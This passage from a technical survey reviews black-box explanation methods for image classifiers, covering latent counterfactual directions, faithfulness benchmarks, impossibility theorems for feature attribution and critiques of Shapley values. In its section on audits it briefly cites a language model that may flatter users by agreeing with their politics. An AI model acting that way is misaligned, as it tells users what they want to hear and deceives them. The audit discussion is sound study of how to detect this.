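2. It decodes each copy, queries the classifier with the image and measures how different the image looks from the original.
3. It trains a small neural network, the proxy, to predict both numbers from the semantic code.
4. It differentiates the proxy to find directions in which the counterfactual loss L changes.
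5. For any new photograph, it tries 128 step sizes along a direction and keeps the image with the lowest loss.

The proxy is a local surrogate. The explainer has full access to it, so it can compute the proxy's gradients. The gradient gives a g-direction, along which the predicted loss changes fastest. The h-directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. They are at right angles to one another, and the loss curves most along the first ones.

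A direction with strong curvature doesn't always change the decision. The visual difference s is at its minimum at the original photograph, so the loss also curves in directions that alter the picture without affecting the classifier. This may be one reason the h-directions varied so much. For smiles, the best three changed 91.4%, 78.1% and 72.7% of decisions.

The sampling in the first step also limits the proxy's accuracy. In 512 dimensions, more than 99% of a ball's volume lies in the outer 1% of its radius. Almost all the sampled codes are therefore nearly 4 away from the photograph's code, and the proxy estimates the gradient at that code from these surrounding points.

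The method needs fairly few queries. In one test, most settings stopped improving after about 8,000 generated images, and even 1,000 gave results close to the best. G-directions changed the decision in 96.0% to 97.5% of cases for age and smiling in faces and 74.7% to 91.4% for five findings in chest X-rays, although the paper describes them as changing it on an entire data set. The paper's claim that a single image is enough applies only to the proxy, because the autoencoder must first be trained on a large collection. Sobieski and Biecek trained one autoencoder from scratch for CelebA and another for the X-rays.

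The choice of photograph also matters more than these rates show. When the researchers repeated the search for age with five source photographs, the resulting directions changed 96.4% of decisions on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points, but they altered faces in visibly different ways. A high rate shows that a direction is enough to change the decision, but other directions may do so equally well.

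### An attribution that counts the same change many times

To get an attribution from a direction, Sobieski and Biecek follow it from the photograph x to a baseline x′ that scores almost 0. They then score pixels instead of latent features. With m images along the path, pixel i receives

B(i) = (x_i − x′_i)/(m − 1) × Σ [f(x^(k+1)) − f(x^(k))] / [x_i^(k+1) − x_i^(k)]

where the sum runs over the steps between successive images. A step in which the pixel doesn't change counts as 0.

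Each ratio is meant to approximate the derivative for one pixel, but it divides the whole change in the score by that pixel's change, even though many pixels change in every step. If a pixel changes by the same amount in every step, the formula reduces to f(x) − f(x′), whatever the pixel shows. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0, two such pixels, one on a tooth and one on a hair clip, would both get 0.90, even if the classifier ignored hair clips. A thousand such pixels would get a total of 900.

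Pixels that change unevenly can get even more attribution. Suppose a pixel's value falls by 10 over two steps, and each step lowers the score by 0.45. If the pixel falls by 5 each time, its attribution is 0.90. If it falls by 1 and then by 9, its attribution is 2.50. The map therefore depends partly on how evenly each pixel changes along the path.

In Sobieski and Biecek's example, the map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose but barely highlights the hair clip. Their method also beat a plain map of the differences between the two images on all three measures of conciseness they used. None of these measures tests whether the classifier responds to the highlighted pixels. Computing A(i) for the latent features would avoid the error because it changes one feature at a time. With 512 features and 50 points, this would take about 25,600 queries per photograph.

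### DiffEx

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta et al., 2025) searches for several directions that each change something different. It also uses a diffusion autoencoder, but adapts it to the classifier by appending the classifier's output to the latent code and training with a penalty, like StylEx's, for changing that output. Training with this penalty normally requires the classifier's gradients.

They then train a set of small networks that each propose one kind of edit. The training rewards edits from the same network for having similar effects on different latent codes, and edits from different networks for having different effects. This step needs no queries.

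The final ranking uses only the classifier's probabilities. The explainer moves a sample of images along each direction, picks the direction with the largest average effect, removes the images it explains well, and repeats with the rest. A low-ranked direction can therefore still affect the classifier's output. Suppose direction A raises the probability by 0.50 for 60 out of 100 images, B does the same for 55 of those 60, and C for 30 of the other 40. A ranks first. After the explainer removes A's 60 images, C ranks second, although B affects more images overall.

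For a classifier that sorted faces by gender, the leading directions shortened the hair or added make-up. For microscope images of breast cancer cells, they reproduced known effects of a drug, such as the loss of nuclei. In a second set of cell images, where another drug had scattered the Golgi apparatus (a structure inside the cell), all the directions reproduced this one effect.

Bourou and colleagues suggest that the directions in the second set looked alike because the images had only two colour channels. The design of the latent code could also explain the similarity. The code contains the classifier's output, so a direction can change that output directly, and the decoder then generates the image features that usually accompany the new value. Several directions could therefore produce the same visible change.

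In a comparison by Bourou and colleagues, the method from *Global Counterfactual Directions* found no counterfactuals for either set of cells. They suspect that one source image can't represent such varied data. The comparison isn't quite even, because DiffEx also used the classifier to train its autoencoder.

### Ranking a dictionary by verified changes

An explainer can also take directions from a fixed dictionary of directions in a foundation model's latent space and test which ones affect the classifier. The disentangled diffusion autoencoder that Bender and Morik presented in January 2026 can reflect a component without using the classifier. Alternatively, it can fit a linear probe P(z) = w·z to the classifier's outputs and move the latent code z along a direction v by −2P(z)/(w·v), which reverses the sign of the probe's score without changing its size.

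This step can be far too large. If P(z) is 1 and w·v is 0.5, the step is −4. If w·v is 0.01, so that the direction hardly affects the probe, the step is −200. Almost any direction can reverse the probe's decision if the explainer moves far enough, but the resulting code may be unlike that of any real photograph.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, published an extended version in October that limits each edit to the range of values observed in real images. It can rank a whole dictionary in four steps:

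1. A lasso regression predicts the difference between the classifier's two class scores from each image's values for the dictionary directions. Directions with non-zero weights become candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, the explainer moves the value to the end of its observed range that should bring the decision closer to changing. It skips the edit if the regression predicts no change.
3. It decodes the edited code and queries the classifier.
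4. It encodes the new image again. The edit counts as a verified flip if the classifier's decision changed and the direction's value moved as intended.

The checks made a large difference for a classifier that told fireboats from lifeboats. A direction for water jets changed the regression's prediction 444 times and the classifier's decision 109 times, with 92 verified flips. Another direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", changed the regression's prediction 309 times but produced only four verified flips.

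The ranking correctly identified water jets as a misleading cue, which the researchers had deliberately planted in the training images. But they had selected those images using the same dictionary direction, which made the cue easier to recover. In a test with artificial pictures of numbers, the true cause and the planted cue ranked first and second among about 1,000 directions, but the encoder had learned from the known factors behind the pictures.

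For a classifier of freight and passenger cars trained on ordinary photographs, railway tracks ranked second and graffiti third. Earlier research had identified graffiti as a misleading cue for freight cars, but the finding about tracks was new.

The ranking can still miss directions that matter. Lasso may drop one of two correlated directions before the explainer tests either with an edited image. Counting flips also ignores changes that don't cross the threshold, however large.

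### Searching over descriptions

UNBOX searches over text instead of latent codes. Its only feedback is the classifier's probability for the target class, which Carnemolla and colleagues convert into written instructions based on a trend and an intensity. The trend is the latest probability minus a moving average of earlier ones, expressed as "up", "down" or "flat". The intensity is the shortfall from a target probability, and it determines how large the next edit should be. For example, if the moving average is 0.40, the target is 0.90 and a new picture scores 0.55, the difference is 0.15, so the trend is "up", and the intensity is 0.35.

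One language model uses these instructions to suggest changes, and another writes the next description in at most 20 words. The program records the most successful descriptions and words. Without this history, the search tended to discard useful words or stop making progress. At the end, the program returns a ranked list of words for the class.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on ImageNet, CelebA and Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird. They compared the words with class names and with captions of training images, and used them to find groups of images on which a classifier fails and to reduce its bias. People also judged the descriptions. The researchers report results competitive with methods that use weights, gradients or training data, though in several cases they claim only to come close.

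Comparing the words with class names can favour the wrong explanation. If a classifier recognises fireboats by their water jets, "spray" explains its decisions better than "fireboat" but matches the class name less well. Training captions would probably mention the spray, but also other common objects that the classifier ignores. Finding groups of misclassified images is a more relevant test because it compares the words with the classifier's behaviour.

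The search can also misattribute an effect when the image generator adds something the description doesn't mention. If the description says "fireboat", the generator may add a water jet, and the search would then attribute the jet's effect to "fireboat".

The methods need the following from the classifier and from other sources:

| Method | From the classifier | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Class probabilities and gradients | Images to train a generator |
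| Sobieski and Biecek | Scores | A trained autoencoder and a source photograph |
| Bourou and colleagues, training | Class probabilities and, normally, gradients | Images to train an autoencoder |
| Bourou and colleagues, ranking | Class probabilities | The trained autoencoder and directions, and sample images |
| Bender and Morik, reflection | Nothing | A foundation model, decoder and dictionary |
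| Bender and Morik, linear probe | Outputs to fit the probe | The same, plus images |
| Bender and colleagues, ranking | Class scores for the regression, then decisions on edited images | The same, plus images |
| Carnemolla and colleagues | The probability of the target class | An image generator and language models |

Bender and colleagues also use their edited images to retrain the classifier, which requires more than query access.

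### Naming a direction

As with ABELE's unnamed latent features, someone has to work out a direction's meaning from the edited pictures. This is difficult if the direction changes different faces in different ways. One of Sobieski and Biecek's directions for age altered a woman's skin and mouth, but in two men it mainly altered the upper lip. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier associates moustaches with age. On CelebA-HQ, the direction they evaluated for age changed an average of 4.5 facial attributes per photograph.

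Calling such a direction "younger" would only restate the classifier's output. The user wants to know which visible property changed that output, and here it may be the skin for one person and the upper lip for another. Sobieski and Biecek also averaged the pixel changes over many faces. The map for age showed mainly the eyebrows, the mouth and one side of the chin, though it is ambiguous, as heat maps usually are.

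Names given to directions before anyone looks at the edits can also be wrong. In the freight-car study, an automatic tool named the top-ranked direction "bin", but the edited images showed that it changed the body of the car. The direction named "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the picture.

The people who inspect the pictures can also misread them, especially if they choose which ones to show. Bender and colleagues selected their illustrative pairs by eye from the verified flips. In a stricter test, one group would name a direction from randomly chosen pairs, and a second group would use that name to predict what the edit will change in new photographs. If the second group predicts badly, the explanation should include the pictures but not the name.

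### Directions that real photographs don't follow

A clearly named latent direction may still have little to do with the classifier's decisions on real photographs. Suppose the score is z₁ + 10z₂ and the decision changes at 0. Across real photographs, z₁ and z₂ vary independently around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. A photograph with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0 scores 1, and lowering either z₁ by 1 or z₂ by 0.1 changes the decision. But the change in z₂ is ten standard deviations, far more than z₂ normally varies across real photographs.

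A search for the smallest change in the latent code would alter mainly z₂, because the score is ten times as sensitive to z₂ as to z₁. But a change of 0.1 in z₂ is ten standard deviations, so such a photograph would almost never occur. Across real photographs, z₁ accounts for 99% of the variance in the score, yet the search would barely change it.

Penalising visible differences doesn't solve this, because a small change can be very unusual. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' data-fit term addresses the problem more directly. The observed ranges in the October method also help, but each applies to only one direction, so a combination of individually normal values can still be rare.

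Some of the experiments may contain such unnatural changes. Sobieski and Biecek applied an autoencoder trained on CelebA faces to three pairs of ImageNet classes and changed about 90% of the decisions, with a rate of 88% for changing "banjo" to "acoustic guitar". They take this as evidence that the method still works when the autoencoder's training data don't match the images. But an autoencoder trained on faces had little chance to learn how banjos differ from guitars, so the rate doesn't show that the edits made the banjos look more like guitars. Bender and colleagues warn that even checking an edit with a second network may not reveal that it is meaningless, because some patterns change both networks' decisions.

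Edits along the "tracks" direction often changed the whole scene and left no railway car in it, and the classifier called the empty track a freight car. This shows that the view down the track can influence the classifier. But in the real photographs with tracks, the classifier got only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars wrong.

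## Whether the explanations describe the classifier

We need to know what an explanation means before we can judge it. For example, an explanation that lists railway tracks as a cause is correct for the edited images but accounts for few mistakes on real photographs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution describes what the classifier does. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this into a number by testing whether the classifier's output can be worked out from the explanation. Let E(x) be the explanation of input x, s a fixed procedure that turns an explanation into a predicted output, and d a measure of the difference between two outputs. The error is then

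average over inputs x of d( f(x), s(E(x)) )

An explanation is completely faithful if the procedure reproduces f(x) for every possible input.

Kumar and Ahuja describe faithful explanations as ones that represent the model's internal computation, but their formula compares only outputs. As with the jacket surrogate, a small error doesn't show how the classifier arrived at its output. Tests with only query access can examine only outputs, so they can check only whether what a score implies about those outputs is true.

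If the edit hides only the smile, a removal score of 0.13 means that hiding the smile lowers the classifier's output by 0.13. A Shapley value is an average, so it may not predict any single output well. In the earlier example, the reference score was 0.30 and the smile's Shapley value was 0.35. Adding the two predicts 0.65 for a face that keeps only the smile, but the classifier gave 0.50. The prediction is wrong even though the Shapley values were exact, because part of the classifier's response appears only when the smile and youth occur together, and a list with one number per feature can't represent that.

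People tend to judge explanations by their plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what they already expect. If a classifier responds to soft studio lighting, "The smile made this face attractive" is still plausible, while the faithful explanation, which cites the lighting, looks odd. Studies in which users rate explanations can therefore measure how clear or convincing the explanations are, but not whether they are correct.

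### Where errors enter

An explanation of a face's score can be wrong because the list of concepts is incomplete. To check this, the explainer can hold the listed concepts fixed and vary everything else, for example by grouping photographs that have the same values on the list and querying the classifier with each. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across all photographs and 0.15 within the groups. Then 36% of the variance (0.15²/0.25²) remains within the groups. Some of it may come from the encoder's mistakes, and the rest from missing concepts. If the list is long, few photographs will match exactly, but the explainer can still vary the lighting, background or crop of a single photograph. If there is a decoder, the reconstruction gap is another sign of missing detail.

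Entangled edits need a different check. Suppose an edit that removes a smile lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.55. The explainer can paste the edited mouth into the original photograph and query the classifier again. If the score is 0.68, the mouth alone lowers it by only 0.03. The explainer can then paste the original mouth into the edited face to measure the effect of the other changes. If that image scores 0.58, those changes lower the score by 0.13, so most of the drop attributed to the smile comes from changes outside the mouth. Pasting can leave visible seams, so the explainer should also paste in a mouth from a slightly brightened copy of the original photograph and confirm that the score hardly changes.

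This doesn't work for age, which affects the whole face. Instead, the explainer can make the same age change with two different image editors and compare the classifier's responses. If the responses differ, at least one editor has changed something besides age. Matching responses are weaker evidence that only age changed, because both editors may have learned from similar photographs to add glasses when they make a face older.

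A classifier may behave differently on an explainer's synthetic images than on real photographs. Researchers can test for this by decoding combinations of concepts that occur in real photographs and comparing the classifier's scores on the decoded images with its scores on the photographs. They can't do this for combinations that never occur, but they can exclude those combinations, for instance by drawing replacements for a young woman only from other young women, and see how much the attributions change. A large change means that the attributions depended on images that can't be checked against photographs.

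Finally, some methods estimate scores instead of observing them. Latent SHAP, for example, estimates the score of each concept mixture from a library of scored images. The explainer can test these estimates without new queries by removing each image in turn, estimating its score from the others and comparing the estimate with the recorded score. This would reveal a badly chosen width σ, but not that Latent SHAP gives credit to concepts that merely correlate with the cause, because those concepts also help predict the removed images' scores.

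### Formulas with computable answers

A more direct way to measure faithfulness is to explain a classifier whose rule is known, such as the hand-written pixel counter that de Mijolla and colleagues used. With a pixel counter, though, a person still has to decide how much credit each feature deserves. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) uses logical formulas instead, because a reference answer can be computed for every feature and input.

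Their reference is the degree of responsibility, a measure from the theory of causation:

r = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before this one becomes decisive. In "A or B" with both false, changing either variable changes the result, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. With both true, A becomes decisive only after B changes, and vice versa, so k is 1 and each has a responsibility of 1/2. An earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues counted a variable as relevant only if changing it alone changed the result, so it counted neither variable as relevant when both were true.

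If each variable appears only once in a formula, a program can compute all the responsibilities in two passes. It first works up from the variables, counting the changes needed to reverse each part of the formula. It then works back down, adding the changes needed elsewhere. For other formulas, it has to check the whole truth table.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated ten formulas for each size from three to ten variables and trained a neural network to reproduce each formula without error. Each network had 12 inputs, some of which its formula ignored. They then compared the explanations with the responsibilities over all possible assignments of true and false. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of scores divide the credit identically. XOR means that exactly one of two statements is true.

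| Method | Access | AND and OR, 3 variables | AND and OR, 10 variables | With NOT and XOR, 3 variables | With NOT and XOR, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | Queries | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Shapley values | Queries | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |

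B-ReX, the researchers' own method, divides the variables into groups and masks them in different combinations to find how many other groups it must mask before one group becomes decisive. It then splits the responsible groups and repeats the search.

The comparison favours B-ReX because B-ReX is designed to approximate responsibility. Shapley values measure something else, so they can differ from responsibility even when both are calculated correctly. For example, in "A XOR B" with A true and B false, changing either variable changes the result, so both have a responsibility of 1. If the explainer replaces missing variables with "false", restoring B changes nothing, so B has a Shapley value of 0.

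Kernel SHAP and direct Shapley estimation estimate the same values, but on one family of three-variable formulas containing XOR, Kernel SHAP identified exactly the relevant variables in 3% of cases and the direct method in 40%. This difference probably comes from sampling error or software settings, since the definition of Shapley values can't explain it. B-ReX isn't always the most accurate method. On the formula "(A XOR B) and (C XOR D)", it found exactly the relevant variables in 64% of cases, compared with 77% for a simple gradient method.

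These tests give the explainer the variables directly, without an encoder or decoder. To test latent attribution in the same way, one could label synthetic images of white shapes with a formula such as "large XOR on the left" and train a classifier on them. The explainer would have to recover size and position from pixels, but one could still compute the responsibilities.

### Deletion tests

Nobody knows the correct explanation for an ordinary classifier, so researchers often delete the highest-scoring concepts first and measure how quickly the classifier's performance falls. They assume it falls faster when the explanation is faithful.

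Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests for two reasons. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept, since painting its pixels grey or setting its value to 0 may leave traces of it or affect other concepts. Second, the altered input may be unlike any real input, which is the objection Frye and colleagues raised against independent replacement. Kumar and Ahuja list six deletion tests from earlier work, and no two use the same combination of deletion method and measure.

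This is a good argument against ranking explanation methods by how far the score falls. If the explanation and the test both hide pixels, they can share errors, as with the masking reference for Hide and Seek. But a deletion test can still refute a specific prediction. If an explanation implies that removing a necktie lowers the score by 0.20, and removing it by inpainting, masking and cropping lowers the score by only 0.02 each time, the explanation is wrong about neckties. The test works best when its deletion method differs from the one used to produce the explanation.

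### The 2025 benchmark of concept explanations

As an alternative, Kumar and Ahuja propose Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. It applies to methods that find concepts as directions in a network's final layer and give each one an importance. SURF predicts the network's raw score for class i by multiplying each concept's value by its importance and adding up the results:

ŷ_i = Σ α_ik c_ik, summing over the concepts k

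where c_ik is the value of concept k in the image and α_ik is its importance for class i. SURF has no parameters to fit. Kumar and Ahuja want the procedure to be this simple because a reader has to perform roughly the same calculation in their head to get from the explanation to the prediction. They measure the average error in the raw scores and, after converting them to probabilities, half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual probabilities. The second error is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all.

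They then tested the measures themselves, starting with a perfect explanation taken directly from the weights of the network's last layer. They replaced the importances with random numbers, then replaced the concepts too. A good measure should give larger errors as the explanation gets worse. The table shows the probability error under SURF and two older measures, one from ConceptSHAP and one from ICE, a method that finds concepts by factorising a network's activations.

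| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so it can't detect when they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure trains a small neural network to reconstruct the classifier's activations from the concepts, and it gave a completely random explanation a better score than a perfect one. SURF's success is less impressive because its formula has the same form as the network's last layer, which guarantees an error of 0 for the perfect explanation.

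Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to compare seven existing methods, each limited to five concepts per output, and concluded that none was faithful. On a 101-class set of object photographs, sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions, had the lowest probability error, at 0.195. ICE's explanations predicted the classifier's top class for 98.9% of images but predicted its confidence poorly, with a probability error of 0.628. On CelebA, some methods predicted the network's attribute labels no better than chance. For age prediction, the best method was off by 3.67 years on average and another by 32.6.

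"None was faithful" is stronger than these numbers support, because SURF has no threshold for a faithful explanation. An error of 3.67 years may be acceptable for some purposes. The results also depend on the limit of five concepts, although allowing more concepts helped only some of the methods.

SURF requires the activations of the final layer, and all seven methods look for concepts inside the network, so the scores don't apply to methods that use only queries. The check with random explanations can be adapted to those methods. An explainer can predict the classifier's output for new photographs from the attributions, shuffle the attributions among the concepts, and predict again. If the shuffled attributions predict about as well, the original ones contain little information about the classifier. Comparing the full set of class probabilities also needs only queries, provided the interface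 returns them, and ICE's result shows that these probabilities can differ greatly even when the top label agrees.

For Shapley values, the explainer has to compare predictions for partial coalitions, such as the face that keeps only its smile, as well as test the predicted score of the complete photograph. Testing only the complete photograph could miss an error that moves credit from one concept to another, because efficiency guarantees that the attributions still add up to the right total for the function being explained.

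### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a broad class of methods, including SHAP, the attribution alone can't reliably show what would happen if a feature changed. Many users want attributions for this purpose.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average output over the background set as the reference score. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would receive if its function were the whole model. The proof also assumes that the feature varies continuously, that some of the background set lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the model can represent a wide variety of functions. Neural networks usually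 meet the last condition.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the strength of a smile, from 0 to 1, and the photograph has a smile of 0.8. Completeness then requires the smile's attribution to equal the photograph's score minus the average score over the background set. Two classifiers might both return 0.70 for this photograph and 0.50 on average, so the smile gets 0.20 in both cases. But near 0.8, a broader smile might raise the first classifier's score and lower the second's. The attribution can't distinguish them because it depends on the background average, which includes scores for people with very different smiles.

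Linearity extends this argument to models with many features. For any behaviour near the photograph and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. It follows that for any rule for reading attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a user's rule correctly identifies, at least 80% of the time, each classifier whose output rises with the smile, then it also labels some falling classifier as rising at least 80% of the time, which is no better than random guessing.

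This describes the worst case. It doesn't show that SHAP is misleading for any particular trained classifier, and SHAP gives the right answer for a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study average performance. In one family of very simple single-feature models, each a random curve minus a straight line, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

They also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For a sample of inputs, they used each attribution method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They checked these predictions by moving each feature through 20 nearby values. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and another local method did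 much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments treated single pixels as features, and few users care what happens if one pixel changes.

### The theorem in a latent space

Replacing pixels with concepts makes the question more useful, but it doesn't generally avoid the theorem. A method with a decoder explains the function F(z) = f(dec(z)), and Shapley values with independent replacement are complete and linear for F too. If the features vary continuously and different latent codes decode to different images, a flexible enough classifier can give F any of the shapes used in the proof. The two classifiers in the smile example already took a latent feature as input.

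Yes-or-no concepts are an exception in simple cases. If "smiling" is the only feature and a share p of the background set is smiling, its attribution for a smiling face is

(1 − p) × [f(smiling) − f(not smiling)]

The sign and size of the effect follow directly. This also holds for several concepts if their effects add up, but not if the concepts interact. In the earlier example with lipstick and eye shadow, each concept had a Shapley value of 0.30 whether hiding it lowered the score by 0, 0.30 or 0.60.

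The theorem also doesn't cover conditional replacement when the features are correlated, because the method isn't linear in the required sense. In the grey-hair example it gave "young" 0.08, while a linear method has to give 0. But this doesn't help a user who wants to know how much looking older would change the woman's score, because the correct answer is 0.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The argument extends to conditional Shapley values when two features have equal effects and play the same causal role. If a user requires a ranking of two such concepts, the order will be arbitrary.

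### Asking the classifier directly

In response to their own theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first and then querying the classifier about it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a broader smile would raise the score can edit the photograph to show one and score it again.

They prove how well this works for detecting whether a classifier responds to a feature at all. Let δ be the range over which the feature can move, ε the smallest change in the output that matters, and L the fastest rate at which the output can change. After n random queries within the range, the probability of detecting a response is at least

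1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula works because an output that can't change abruptly, and that changes by ε at one point, must also change at nearby points. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query has a 40% chance of finding the response, so five queries have a 92% chance. If the classifier ignores the feature, the test never gives a false positive.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to move independently. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels, which requires roughly 20,000 queries at the same settings. This is a good argument for latent features, because if one latent feature makes the whole watermark fade in and out, the problem has a single dimension again. However, the user has to know L, and a decoder can turn a small change in a latent feature into a large change in the image. If L is 10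 instead of 1, reaching 90% takes 57 queries instead of 5.

The theorem doesn't apply to a direct test, because the test measures the behaviour in question. Entanglement is still a problem, since the classifier responds to everything the edit changed. A direct test also doesn't divide the original score among the features, which is what many users wanted from Shapley values.

*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) combines the two approaches. The method starts with a counterfactual and computes Shapley values for the difference between it and the original input. These values show which parts of the change to keep. Across four data sets and twelve models, the method achieved the same effects with 26% to 45% of the original edits. A rejected loan applicant would therefore have fewer things to change, and a query could confirm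 that those changes were enough.

### Relevant features that score zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a non-zero Shapley value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value.

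*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a smaller example with two yes-or-no features. The model returns 1 whenever the first feature is present. If the first is absent, it returns 1.5 when the second is present and −0.5 when it isn't. For an input with both features, the first guarantees the output of 1, so the second is irrelevant.

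If all four combinations are equally common, the average output is 0.75. If the explainer restores the first feature before the second, the average rises to 1, a change of 0.25. If it restores the second feature before the first, the average rises to 1.25, and restoring the first feature then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. The first feature's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 0. The second feature adds 0.50 when restored first and nothing when restored last, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

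*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates the criticism that the counterexamples are small and artificial. Létoffé and colleagues have since added models with continuous inputs and outputs. These were also constructed for the purpose, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained classifiers.

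The Shapley values in the example are correct, because they average an increase and an equal decrease, which gives 0. The dummy axiom guarantees that a feature the model doesn't use scores 0, but a feature it does use can also score 0. Someone checking a classifier for dependence on gender therefore can't rule out that dependence from a score of 0.

The objectors' remedy is to keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the choice of value function is the only cause of the problem. The new one is

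v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the example, the first feature now scores 1 and the second scores 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple change to the standard SHAP software that corrects some of the problems.

The new scores lose information about the size of an effect. Suppose replacing the smile can lower the classifier's output by 0.50, replacing the glasses can lower it by 0.10, and the user treats any change above 0.05 as a different prediction. Only holding both features fixed guarantees the same prediction, so each feature gets a score of 1/2.

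With query access, the explainer also can't prove that a set of features guarantees a prediction, because there are too many inputs to try. Létoffé and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches the user's on those features gets the same prediction. With 39 facial attributes, the user's photograph may be the only one in the sample with its values on a given ten, and those ten then pass without a real test. If the list of attributes is incomplete, two photographs that match on every attribute can get different predictions. Then even the full list fails, and every attribute scores 0.

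Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average overlap ranged from 0.00 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which is clearly wrong for the iris data. The disagreement on the other data sets shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but it does not show which ranking is more useful.

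### Whether an audit needs more than queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (January 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system will miss important problems. It calls black-box explanations unreliable because they often fail to identify which input features cause an output. Auditors also can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses bias the results. They can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, and a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased.

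It also points out that queries can demonstrate a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. Its example is a language model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor can ask many questions and find no flattery, but the next question might produce some. With access to the activations, the auditor can try to train a second model to read the user's politics from them. If this proves impossible, the language model probably can't adapt its answers to the user's politics either. An auditor could look for gender in a face classifier's activations in the same way. Failing to find it would be better evidence that the classifier doesn't use gender than any number of edited photographs, though finding it would prove little, since the classifier might not use it.

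But internal access doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. All seven methods in Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark could read the network's activations, and most of them still predicted its outputs badly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* also describes methods for interpreting a network's internals as imperfect and still under development. It proposes ways to give auditors deeper access without leaking the model, such as interfaces that run an auditor's analysis on the developer's computers, or secure rooms at the developer's offices.

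*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024) argues for query access because it lets auditors test a system before or after its release without seeing trade secrets, and attribute whatever they observe to the system itself. The paper acknowledges that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits will need extra information, such as the probabilities behind each output. It recommends query access as a minimum, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

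The later paper treats an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much more access the audit needs. The auditor starts by presuming, for example, that the system complies with the law, and sets in advance how much evidence is needed to overturn that presumption. Suppose a regulator allows gender to change a face classifier's score by at most 0.02 on average. An auditor edits the apparent gender in 400 photographs and finds an average change of 0.035, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.005, so the result is three standard errors above the limit.

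This is strong evidence that the edits change the score by more than the regulator allows. The developer could still object that the editor also added make-up, and the auditor would have to respond with further edits that keep the make-up fixed. Shapley values could help the auditor decide which concepts to test first, but they wouldn't settle the dispute.

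## Whether the explanations stay the same when they should

An auditor might explain the same photograph twice and find that the smile scores 0.08 the first time and 0.05 the second. Stability is the degree to which an attribution stays the same under changes that should not matter. There are four common reasons for a score to change:

| What differs between the two runs | What a different score means |
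|---|---|
| The random choice of coalitions | Sampling error |
| The background set | Sampling error if both sets come from the same population, and otherwise an answer to a different question |
| The latent representation | The explainer measured different features, or measured the same ones differently |
| A small detail of the photograph | The classifier responds differently, or the encoder or decoder made an error |

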